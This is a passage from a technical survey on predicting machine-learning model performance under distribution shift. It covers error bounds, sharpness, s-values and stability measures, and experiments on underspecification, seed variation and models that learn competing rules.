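The method is of limited use as a forecast because it needs target labels, and anyone with labelled target examples can run the model on them and measure its error directly. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes the result as pre-deployment error prediction. DataShifts is more useful for explaining a drop in performance, since it separates the covariate and concept terms.

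The main test on real data came from a competition to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure. The 2025 paper trained a small network on the largest enzyme family and tested it on 179 others. The 2026 paper trained on 60 families and tested on 120. In both, the estimated bounds followed the measured errors closely, though the papers show this in scatter plots and give no correlation or average gap. Chen and Xia attribute the failures to large concept shifts between families, which an assessor could not have measured from the source families alone.

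They also tested the bound on images, using representations as inputs. On ColoredMNIST, handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label, the bound tracked test error throughout training. It was looser on PACS, where the same kinds of object appear in different artistic styles, but still followed the trend in test error within each run. When ColoredMNIST's relation between colour and label was reversed in the target, the estimated concept shift was about 1.45.

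### Sharpness and a bound from flat minima

Sharpness is how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss. At a minimum of the loss, small random changes with variance s² in each weight raise it by about ½ · s² · tr(H) on average. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along each weight.

Curvature alone can mislead because it depends on how a network divides its scale between layers. In a model that predicts w · a · x, doubling w and halving a changes no prediction but divides the curvature in w by four. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, use a definition that corrects for this:

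κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H).

Their bound divides all possible examples, each an input with its label, into K cells. Within a cell, the model's loss on any example differs from its loss on a training example by at most ε. With n training examples, n target examples and a loss of at most M, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target loss ≤ training loss + M · D + 2ε + 3M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n).

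D is the sum, over all cells, of the difference between the share of training examples and the share of target examples in each cell. If the new scanner moves every image but leaves it in the same cell, D is zero. Larger cells make this more likely but increase ε, while smaller cells increase K. Because each cell covers labels as well as inputs, computing D requires labelled target examples.

Sharpness enters through a limit on ε. Leaving out a small term that shrinks as the network widens, the result is

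ε ≤ (r²/2) · (n′κ + 4Lr/3),

where r is a distance within the cells, L limits how fast the curvature of the loss changes there, and n′ is at most n. A flatter minimum therefore lowers the ceiling on ε, though a sharp one does not prove that ε is large. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer with random, fixed weights, and training changes only the output weights.
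- The loss is convex in the prediction, and its curvature changes smoothly within each cell.
- In every cell, the training example with the highest loss lies within r of a point where the loss is lowest.

Even then, the inequality holds only with some probability over the random weights. If an input's squared length equals its number of dimensions, as in one of the paper's corollaries, the formula gives only about 0.2 for this probability in high dimensions. That corollary instead bounds the average ε under further conditions.

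#### What the tests support

Zou and colleagues compared their bound with an older one on synthetic data containing a core feature and a spurious feature. Only the older bound grew with model size. However, they used 500 training examples and 1,000 cells. With M equal to 1 and 95% confidence, this makes the last term of their bound alone 5, which is five times the largest possible loss. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1.25 million examples.

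Zou and colleagues also tested ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. They trained on 50 examples and then rotated the true weight vector, which changes the labels but not the inputs. Stronger penalties produced flatter minima and smaller increases in loss.

Shrinking the predictions could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1, the inputs are independent with unit variance, and data are plentiful. The penalised model then learns c times the true vector, with c between 0 and 1, and its squared error after a rotation by angle α is

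1 + c² − 2c · cos α.

After a half-turn, the error is 4 for the unpenalised model (c = 1), 2.25 for c = 0.5, and 1 for a model that predicts zero for everything. Without any rotation, the errors are 0, 0.25 and 1. The flattest model has the lowest error under a large shift because its predictions are always zero.

They also trained four-layer networks to recognise rotated digits, holding out one angle at a time. Networks at flatter minima tended to be more accurate on the held-out angle. This is evidence about trained networks, but it doesn't test the theorem, because these networks fall outside its assumptions.

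### A shortcut that stability measurements miss

Suppose the label and two features are each −1 or +1. A shortcut feature matches the label in 95% of source cases and 10% of target cases, while a core feature matches it in 90% of both. One classifier uses the sign of the shortcut feature as its predicted label, and the other uses the sign of the core feature.

Neither classifier's answer changes when either feature moves by less than 1. Swapping the two features turns one classifier into the other, so any noise that treats the features alike affects both classifiers equally. Yet the shortcut classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 10% out of distribution, while the core classifier's stays at 90%. Someone who chose by source accuracy and used stability to break ties would pick the shortcut classifier.

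Measuring sharpness doesn't help. If each classifier is a logistic regression on its one feature, trained to its minimum, κ per training example is 0.41 for the shortcut and 0.43 for the core feature. The Lipschitz constant of the predicted probabilities is 0.74 for the shortcut and 0.55 for the core feature. This favours the core classifier, but only because that classifier is less confident. If the shortcut had agreed with 85% of source labels, its constant would have been 0.43, which would have favoured the shortcut. None of these numbers depends on the target, so they would be the same if the shortcut agreed with 99% of target labels.

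Training for stability can even increase reliance on a shortcut. If the shortcut took the values −2 and +2, a perturbation of 1.5 could reverse the core feature but not the shortcut. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes. It finds that in linear regression, training against perturbations of limited total size (the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms) increases reliance on spurious features. When the change to each feature is limited separately (the ℓ∞ norm), reliance increases only if the spurious features have the larger scale. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that ℓ∞ perturbations instead reduce reliance on spurious features when the training data are moderately biased.

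### Why no source-only measure can exclude concept shift

The example illustrates a general limit. Any two-class model with 5% error on the source would also have 5% error on a target identical to the source, but 95% error on a target with the same inputs and every label reversed. A measure computed only from the source has the same value in both cases, so any upper bound on target error that is based on it and holds for both must be at least 95%. This is true for any layer and any perturbation.

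Even without such a reversal, a perfectly stable classifier's error can rise. In the retinal study, a classifier that labelled every photograph abnormal would have a Lipschitz constant of zero and would never change on retraining. Its error, which equals the share of normal cases, would still rise from about 21% to 51%.

#### What unlabelled target data can reveal

Unlabelled target inputs give a warning in the shortcut example. If the two features err independently given the label, they disagree in 14% of source cases and 82% of target cases. But we cannot tell from the inputs which feature has failed. The input distribution would be exactly the same if the shortcut still agreed with 95% of target labels and the core feature agreed with only about 14%, in which case the shortcut classifier would be the better one.

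Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if this knowledge and the stated assumptions leave a single possible labelling rule for the target.

Standard bounds put the missing information into the joint error, the lowest combined source and target error of any single classifier in a chosen class. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a current form:

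target error ≤ source error + joint error + discrepancy.

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from source to target, in how often the model disagrees with a classifier in the chosen class.

If the class contains the two classifiers in the example and their reversals, the joint error is 0.20 and the discrepancy is 0.68 for both classifiers. The ceiling on target error is then 0.93 for the shortcut classifier and 0.98 for the core classifier. Their true target errors are 0.90 and 0.10. A coin toss has a ceiling of 0.70, so choosing the lowest ceiling would select the coin toss.

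Stavropoulos also derives a tighter bound without the source-error term, but here it only lowers the three ceilings to 0.92, 0.97 and 0.65. The paper's framework allows an algorithm to reject a target instead of giving a guarantee, but the algorithm must accept when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, even if every label is reversed. In that case the joint error is 1, so the guarantee holds but allows any target error.

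### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

An assessor who has only source data can assume that the labelling rule will not change and that the inputs will move by no more than a stated distance. The Lipschitz bound then gives a ceiling on the target loss, if someone can also justify the constant for the loss. Alternatively, the assessor can assume that the target will be a mixture of the source domains. A theorem by Yeom and colleagues implies that the target loss is then an average of the losses on those domains, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. A hospital with a new type of patient would break this assumption.

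Unlabelled target inputs allow an exact calculation under either of two assumptions. If the labelling rule is unchanged and every kind of target input also occurs in the source, one can reweight source cases by how common their inputs are in the target relative to the source. Under label shift, one can reweight them by the change in class frequency. Garg and colleagues show that no single method works under both assumptions.

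For example, suppose a disease affects 20% of source patients, and a clinical sign appears in 90% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it. A classifier that diagnoses the disease whenever the sign is present has an error of 10%. In the target, half of the patients have the sign. If the disease has become more common but the sign is still as frequent among patients with the disease and among those without it, the error is still 10%. If instead the probability of disease is unchanged both for patients with the sign and for those without it, the error is about 17%. The target inputs are the same in both cases.

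These calculations assume exact knowledge of the distributions, and learning from finite samples is harder. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered three assumptions: the input distributions are similar, some classifier in the chosen class has low error on both, and the labelling rule is unchanged. They proved that if either of the first two is dropped, successful learning is not guaranteed, even if the labelling rule is unchanged. Reweighting can also greatly help learning on one task and badly harm it on another when the available data cannot distinguish the two.

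*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes a search for a simple classifier that agrees with the model on source inputs but disagrees with it on target inputs. The bound instead assumes that the model's error rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with this classifier does. In the shortcut example, a search over linear classifiers would find the core classifier and give an upper bound of 0.73 on target error, ignoring sampling error. The true target error is 0.90, so the assumption fails.

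One can also assume that some feature keeps the same relation to the label in the source and target distributions. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) shows that this assumption can make learning possible where worst-case theory rules it out, but that identifying the right feature may be the main difficulty. If the shortcut agrees with 95% of labels in a single source and the core feature agrees with 90%, we cannot tell from that source which feature is stable. If those figures were 70% and 90% in a second source, they would point to the core feature, but we would still be assuming that its relation to the label holds in the target.

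## The smallest shift that breaks a fixed model

An assessor measures distributional stability by choosing an unacceptable error rate and computing the smallest shift that would produce it. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) compares this with an argument from the 1950s about smoking and lung cancer. Researchers found the link credible because a hidden cause would have had to be implausibly strong to explain it away.

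### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the idea to statistical estimates. Suppose a trial finds that a job programme raises earnings on average. They ask how different the participants would have to be for the average effect to disappear. If P is the source distribution and θ(Q) is the value of the estimated quantity under another distribution Q, then

s = the largest value of exp(−D(Q‖P)) over all Q with θ(Q) = 0.

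D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift could change the sign of the estimate, while an s-value of 0 means no shift in the search could.

When θ is the average of some quantity Z, the search over distributions reduces to a search over one number, λ:

s = minimum over λ of E_P[exp(λZ)].

The closest distribution with an average of zero comes from multiplying the probability of each value z by a factor proportional to exp(λz). If Z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the s-value is exp(−μ²/2σ²). An effect that averages one standard deviation above zero has an s-value of 0.61, and one that averages two standard deviations above zero has an s-value of 0.14. σ is the spread between individuals, so collecting more data lowers the p-value but not the s-value. Gupta and Rothenhäusler mainly intend s-values for ranking estimates, but suggest treating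 anything above 0.6 as a sign of instability.

*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) warns that if every kind of shift is allowed, a very small one can usually change the sign. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that rankings can be just as fragile. In Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) changed the top-ranked model. As a reweighting of the votes, that is a divergence of only 0.00003.

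Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore also define a directional s-value, which allows only the distribution of a chosen variable, such as age, to change. The distribution of everything else given that variable stays the same. If the programme helps people of every age, no change in the mix of ages can reverse the average effect, so the directional s-value is 0.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler tried this on data from a 1970s US job programme with 722 participants and an average effect of $820 on yearly earnings. Changing the distribution of age, education or previous earnings alone could reverse the sign of the effect. Two parts of the same data gave estimates with opposite signs, about +$1,637 and −$848. Starting with data mostly from the second part, they reweighted participants to match the first part's average age, education and previous earnings, which brought the estimate closer to the first part's.

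An estimate with an s-value of 0 can still be fragile. Anscombe's quartet consists of four small datasets with the same fitted slope and p-value. In the fourth, ten of the eleven points have the same x value, so the slope depends entirely on the remaining point. The slope's s-value is 0 because no reweighting of the eleven points can make the slope zero, but a single new observation could.

### From signs to error rates

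Namkoong and colleagues replace the change of sign with a limit on cost. If R is the cost of a case and y is the limit, the stability of the model is

I = the smallest D(Q‖P) over all Q with E_Q[R] ≥ y
  = maximum over λ of (λy − ln E_P[exp(λR)]).

A larger I means a more stable model, and exp(−I) puts it on the same scale as the s-value.

The result depends heavily on the choice of R. If R is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the smallest shift makes the wrong answers more common. I then depends only on the average error, so two models with equal source accuracy always have the same I. For prediction models, Namkoong and colleagues instead define R as the error rate given some chosen variables, and allow only the distribution of those variables to shift. They estimate these error rates with a second model.

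#### An example with two subgroups

Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% in one subgroup and 40% in another, and the second subgroup makes up 10% of the source. The overall error is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085.

If q is the second subgroup's share in the target, the error there is 0.05 + 0.35q. It reaches 15% when q is 0.10/0.35, or about 28.6%. The divergence is then

0.286 × ln(0.286/0.1) + 0.714 × ln(0.714/0.9) ≈ 0.135.

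For comparison, the change in the share of normal cases in the retinal study had a divergence of about 0.22.

If the error rates within the subgroups stay the same, any change in the subgroups' shares with a divergence below 0.135 keeps the error below 15%. A second model with an error of 8.5% in both subgroups would have the same source accuracy, but no change in the subgroups' shares could break it, so its I would be infinite. If individual cases can be reweighted in any way, the smallest breaking shift has a divergence of about 0.023 for both models.

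*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses a related measure, α*, which is the smallest subpopulation size, as a share of the source, at which even the worst subpopulation has an acceptable error. In the example, the worst subpopulation of a given size consists of the whole second subgroup plus enough cases from the first to reach that size. Its error is 15% when it makes up 35% of the source.

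| Measure for the first model, with a limit of 15% | Value | More stable models have |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the second subgroup at which the model breaks | 28.6% | Higher values |
| Divergence I | 0.135 | Higher values |
| exp(−I) | 0.87 | Lower values |
| α* | 0.35 | Lower values |

### Moving the inputs as well

Reweighting cannot represent a blurred image or a wrongly recorded income, because these create inputs that the source may never have contained. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow both kinds of change. Each source case ẑ starts with a weight of 1, can move to a new position z, and can take a new weight w. Their criterion is the smallest average value of

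θ₁ · w · d(z, ẑ) + θ₂ · (w ln w − w + 1)

for which the weights average 1 and the weighted loss reaches the limit. The first term is the cost of moving cases, and the second is the cost of reweighting them. The distance d is the squared distance between the two inputs, and is infinite if the label changes.

The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set how heavily the criterion penalises moving inputs and reweighting the data, respectively. If θ₁ is infinite, no input can move, and the criterion is θ₂ times the divergence I for unrestricted reweighting. If θ₂ is infinite, only the inputs can move. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ equal to 5.

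In the subgroup example, the model must get another 6.5% of cases wrong. Suppose the cases that are easiest to change each lie at a squared distance of 0.5 from an input that the model gets wrong. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25, moving them there is a shift of size 0.0325, while reweighting individual cases is a shift of about 0.0056. Measuring the inputs in units ten times as large would divide squared distances by 100 and reduce the size of the first shift to 0.0003. The choice of units can therefore change which kind of shift appears more dangerous. The Kullback-Leibler divergence avoids this problem because rescaling the inputs does not change it.

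#### What it revealed about models

Blanchet and colleagues first compared small neural networks that predicted whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained one network in the ordinary way, one by adversarial training and one by tilted training, which gives extra weight to cases with a high loss. The last two were more stable than the first. Adversarial training did better when the criterion emphasised moved inputs, and tilted training when it emphasised reweighting. The same pattern appeared in predictions of public health insurance and of deaths among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil.

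However, adversarial training here penalises moved inputs with the same squared distance that the criterion uses, and tilted training minimises the same kind of exponential average as in the formula for I. The comparison confirms that the criterion responds to the changes it was built to measure, but it doesn't test whether the criterion predicts performance on a new population.

#### What it revealed about features

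They then allowed only one feature to move at a time, with an error limit of 40%. If a small shift is enough to reach that limit, the model is sensitive to that feature. For both income and insurance, a neural network and a logistic regression were sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. The income network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group where it did worst. Adversarial training on the American Indian feature alone improved worst-group accuracy more than training on all the racial features did.

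In the COVID-19 data, both models were sensitive to age. The logistic regression tended to predict survival for younger patients and death for older ones, whatever their symptoms. Its accuracy was high for patients under 40 and patients 70 or over, but its macro-F1, which gives deaths and survivals equal weight, was much lower. Training a separate model for each age group raised macro-F1 in both groups.

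These findings are useful for diagnosis because the criterion pointed to weaknesses that average accuracy had hidden. But the evaluation data came from the same populations as the training data, so the experiments do not show whether the more stable models would do better after a real shift.

### Did the more stable models do better later?

Namkoong and colleagues ran a more direct test using a US health survey. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether low-income people had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks, then tested them on later years up to 2018. For the measure, they allowed shifts in a short list of variables, including employment and home visits by health workers, and set the limit at an error rate of about 44%.

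| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability I | Performance in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 | Fell substantially |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | Remained stable |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | Remained stable |

LightGBM, the model that later failed, was the least stable by this measure, even though it had the lowest error in 2015. It was also the least stable at other limits between 28% and 50%. But the sizes of the gaps between models were misleading. The random forest scored much closer to LightGBM than to logistic regression, yet it performed about as well as logistic regression in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

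LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed a great deal. The variables allowed to shift happened to include this number, but an assessor who had left it out could have missed the problem.

Li and colleagues provide a second test with later data, using satellite images labelled by land use. They compared four networks that were 59% to 61% accurate on images taken up to 2013. On those images, they estimated each network's average loss in the worst subpopulation of each size, defining subpopulations by details such as region, year and cloud cover. A network based on CLIP, which was pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs, had the lowest worst-case losses. It was 56% accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate, compared with 31% to 33% for the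 others.

Choosing by average loss on the earlier images would have selected a different network, which was the least accurate on the later ones. The result agrees with the measure, but Li and colleagues included the CLIP network because earlier work had already found that such networks did well on this dataset, so its win was not surprising.

Namkoong and colleagues also tested three rules for scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A reinforcement-learning policy had the lowest average cost under the original conditions (1,869, compared with 1,904 for a simple priority rule). The simple rule was slightly more stable (I = 0.236, compared with 0.225) and performed better under five simulated changes, such as a sudden increase in arrivals. This is weaker evidence than the survey, because the researchers chose the changes themselves.

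The two tests on later data cover seven models in total. They suggest that these measures can identify an unusually fragile or robust model among models with similar source accuracy. They do not show that a model with twice the breaking distance will lose half as much accuracy, or that the measures can reliably rank models with similar scores.

### How to interpret a breaking distance

A hospital manager can use local records to check the statement "The model fails if this subgroup grows from 10% to 29% of patients." A divergence of 0.135 is harder to judge and does not by itself show whether such a shift is likely.

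A shift larger than the breaking distance may do no harm. If the error limit in the subgroup example were 12%, the breaking divergence would be 0.044. A hospital with no patients from the second subgroup has a divergence of 0.105, more than twice as large, but the model's error there is 5%. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found a similar pattern with real data. Two outside sites had large shifts in their images, but a tumour classifier lost substantial performance at only one.

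Small samples make the breaking distance uncertain. With 50 labelled cases from the second subgroup, 20 of them wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 26% to 54%. Even if the 5% error in the first subgroup is exact, the breaking share could be from 21% to 47%, and the divergence from 0.05 to 0.44. The breaking distance is especially hard to estimate for high limits, because it then depends on rare cases. Namkoong and colleagues prove that for long-tailed losses, above a certain limit, no method can improve with more data at the usual rate. Halving the estimation error normally takes four times as much data, but at a high enough limit it can take sixteen times as much.

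The search also leaves out many shifts. Reweighting can't add a kind of patient who never appears in the source data, and changing the subgroup shares leaves the error within each subgroup fixed. If a new scanner raised the first subgroup's error from 5% to 12.2%, the overall error would reach 15% without a change in the shares. The optimal transport version can create new inputs, but each moved input keeps its old label. Squared distance may also be a poor measure of how scanners or patients differ.

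The smallest shift that breaks a model is the worst possible shift of its size, and real shifts may be less damaging. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined 680 replications of social-science experiments at 65 sites. Differences in participants' recorded characteristics did not fully explain why results varied between sites. The relationship between those characteristics and outcomes also shifted, but often by less than the characteristics themselves when both shifts were measured on a standard scale. Prediction intervals that assumed the worst case were much wider than necessary.

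If the same pattern held for deployed models, unlabelled target data could help an assessor judge the size of the hidden part of a shift. But the laboratories in these projects were trying to copy one another's methods, and Jin and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold when the recruitment strategy changes, for example from university students to middle-aged adults.

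## Experiments on models that agree in training and differ off-distribution

The previous section's tests on later data compared different kinds of model, such as boosted trees and logistic regression, so many differences between them could explain why one lasted better. Controlled experiments remove most of these differences by training the same network on the same data many times, changing little more than the random seed. Researchers then check that the copies score equally well in distribution. If the copies behave differently out of distribution, the cause must be something that in-distribution accuracy doesn't measure, and researchers can test whether a stability measure detects it.

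### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that off-distribution differences between models that agree in training are a common cause of failure in deployment. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data.

In the earlier shortcut example, the shortcut predicted source labels better than the core feature, so training would favour it every time and every copy would fail the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. If the two features had been equally accurate on source data, an ID test could not have distinguished the two classifiers, and which one training produced might have depended on the random seed.

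Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. This growth rate can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. In the standard epidemic model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% with the first pair and below 5% with the second. The forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happens to start.

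#### The image experiment

For their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, varying only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a single pre-trained version, varying the seed and how they initialized the new layer's weights. They then stress-tested the models on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur to ImageNet photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

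| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

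On pixelated images, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much as it did on ordinary ones. In-distribution accuracy had no correlation clearly different from zero with accuracy on the corrupted images. Its rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, which could also be chance, and 0.47 for BiT.

Accuracy hides part of the variation. The ResNet-50 copies had nearly equal accuracy on ObjectNet, but any two of them gave different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes. (Disagreement of this kind can also serve as an estimate of error when labels are missing.)

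The seed effect was still small compared with the effect of the shift. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by about 56 points on average, and nearly all copies would have scored between 15% and 25%. Even a measure that perfectly predicted the differences between copies would not have predicted most of this drop.

#### Medicine and language

The same pattern appeared in models closer to deployment. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies' predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on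 the new one. A similar test of a skin-condition classifier was less conclusive, because chance could explain the variation between copies for three of the four skin types tested.

In a genetics experiment, the models differed in an arbitrary choice of input features rather than in their random seed. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a model can use any one variant from a correlated group. The researchers built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure from different choices of variants, using data from a mostly British population. All the models had similar accuracy on British test data, but this accuracy was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on people outside that population (rank correlation 0.135).

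Copies of a language model differed in how much they relied on a shortcut. The researchers trained BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 copies were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate. They then measured how closely each copy's association between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its correlation.

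### What later seed studies found

Copies of a network can score differently on a test set without any of them being better, because each gets slightly different borderline images right and some are lucky with the images in the test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this luck by training 60,000 copies of an image network on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the best and worst copies were 1.4 points apart in test accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of copies on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. The standard deviation in true in-distribution accuracy was about 0.03 points.

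On shifted test data, however, copies differed substantially in their true accuracy. The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues fits this finding. Their copies varied no more on ImageNet than randomly distributed errors would produce, but they varied more than that on ObjectNet. Choosing the seed with the best ID score is therefore of little use for either distribution, because seeds barely differ in true accuracy on the source, and the ID score usually does not indicate which seed is better on the target.

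#### Comparisons of medical models

Seed variation also affects claims that one model is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results for seven medical-imaging tasks. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 in AUROC or Dice score (the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of an organ or tumour). Averaging several networks into an ensemble reduced this deviation, in one case from 0.024 to 0.005.

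They then added this variation to the standard error of a comparison between models A and B. For outlines,

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 · s_A · s_B · r) / n + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where s is the spread of a model's scores across patients, r is the correlation between the two models' scores, n is the number of test patients and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. A larger test set shrinks the first term but not the δ terms. If both δs are 0.01, they alone give a standard error of 0.014, so a difference must exceed about 0.023 to be significant at the 5% level, however many patients are in the test. In their simulations, Sanchez and colleagues put the practical threshold at more than 3 points. For classification with fewer than 300 test cases, even a lead of 6 points left more than a 5% chance that the ranking was wrong.

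These thresholds may be too high. The seed variation came from test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, and Jordan proves that, on average, such figures overestimate the variation in true accuracy. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups. Their simulation doesn't include a distribution shift, which could increase the variation.

#### Cases with little variation

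Copies of a model trained with different random seeds sometimes behave alike under distribution shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports minimal variation between seeds for five kinds of model on three datasets. This may be because concept shift is common in tabular data and would harm all copies in the same way.

In *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026), a model that answers questions about liver scans was 66.5% accurate on internal data and 52.2% on external data. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.35 and 0.47 points, so the model lost about 14 points on external data whichever seed was used. But with only three seeds, an observed standard deviation of 0.47 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.0, assuming a normal distribution.

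*MVC-Bench* (2026), which also used three seeds, examined calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) in medical models that combine images and text. Some models had nearly the same calibration error with every seed, but for one version of MedCLIP the standard deviation was 2.49 points. A supplier therefore can't assume that the variation across seeds measured on one architecture applies to another.

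### Grammar tasks that allow two rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used grammar tasks in which only two rules fit the training examples. This makes it easier to tell what two copies of a model have learned differently than it is with photographs. In the main task, a small language model turns a statement into a question, such as "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. A hierarchical rule, the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move "will" in this example, so both give the right answer.

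The hierarchical rule turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule turns it into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions and the ID test contained only sentences on which the rules agree, and the OOD test contained only sentences on which they differ. A model that follows either rule therefore scores 100% on the ID test, but on the OOD test it scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

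The training data also included statements that the model had to copy, and these influenced which rule it learned. In some, a relative clause interrupted the main clause, as in "The dog that can swim will bark." None of the 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule without such statements, but most did when all the copied statements had this structure.

#### Measuring instability during training

Qin and colleagues saved each model every 2,000 steps during 300,000 steps of training and measured its OOD accuracy each time. They summarised the changes as total variation:

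TV = average over checkpoints of |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|.

A run that stays at one accuracy has a TV of 0. A run that alternates between 20% and 60% has a TV of 0.4, and one that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a TV of less than 0.01. (This measure has no connection with the total variation distance between two distributions.)

Models were trained with 50 seeds on each of five mixtures of copied statements. In-distribution (ID) accuracy stayed stable throughout training and was the same for every seed. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy stabilised in some runs and fluctuated widely in others. All the stable runs ended at either 100% or 0% OOD accuracy, so runs stabilised only when the model consistently applied one rule. The more unstable a run was, the less consistently the final model applied either rule. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the linear rule, some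 seeds produced stable models that followed one rule and others produced stable models that followed the other, all from the same data.

Stability in this experiment showed that a model had settled on a rule, but not that the rule was correct. A model that got every OOD question wrong was as stable as one that got them all right.

Training could also be stable when the models had not learned a general rule. The researchers varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than five, training was stable because the models memorised the structures, and they could apply the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, OOD accuracy oscillated, and with 50 or more, the models reliably settled on a rule.

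An assessor could not use total variation as a source-only measure, because it requires labelled OOD examples as well as training checkpoints. The composition of the training data gave a more useful advance warning, because it indicated which rule a model was likely to learn and whether results would vary between seeds. But Qin and colleagues could interpret it only because they knew which sentence structures favoured each rule. They also caution that their findings may not extend to larger models or to models trained on many tasks.

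### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

A source-only forecast would have to rely on signs of the rule inside the trained model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small Transformers that classified strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. The models had one to three layers and differed in seed, number of attention heads per layer and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

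Two rules again fit the training data. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The OOD strings, such as `())(`, satisfied only the counting rule.

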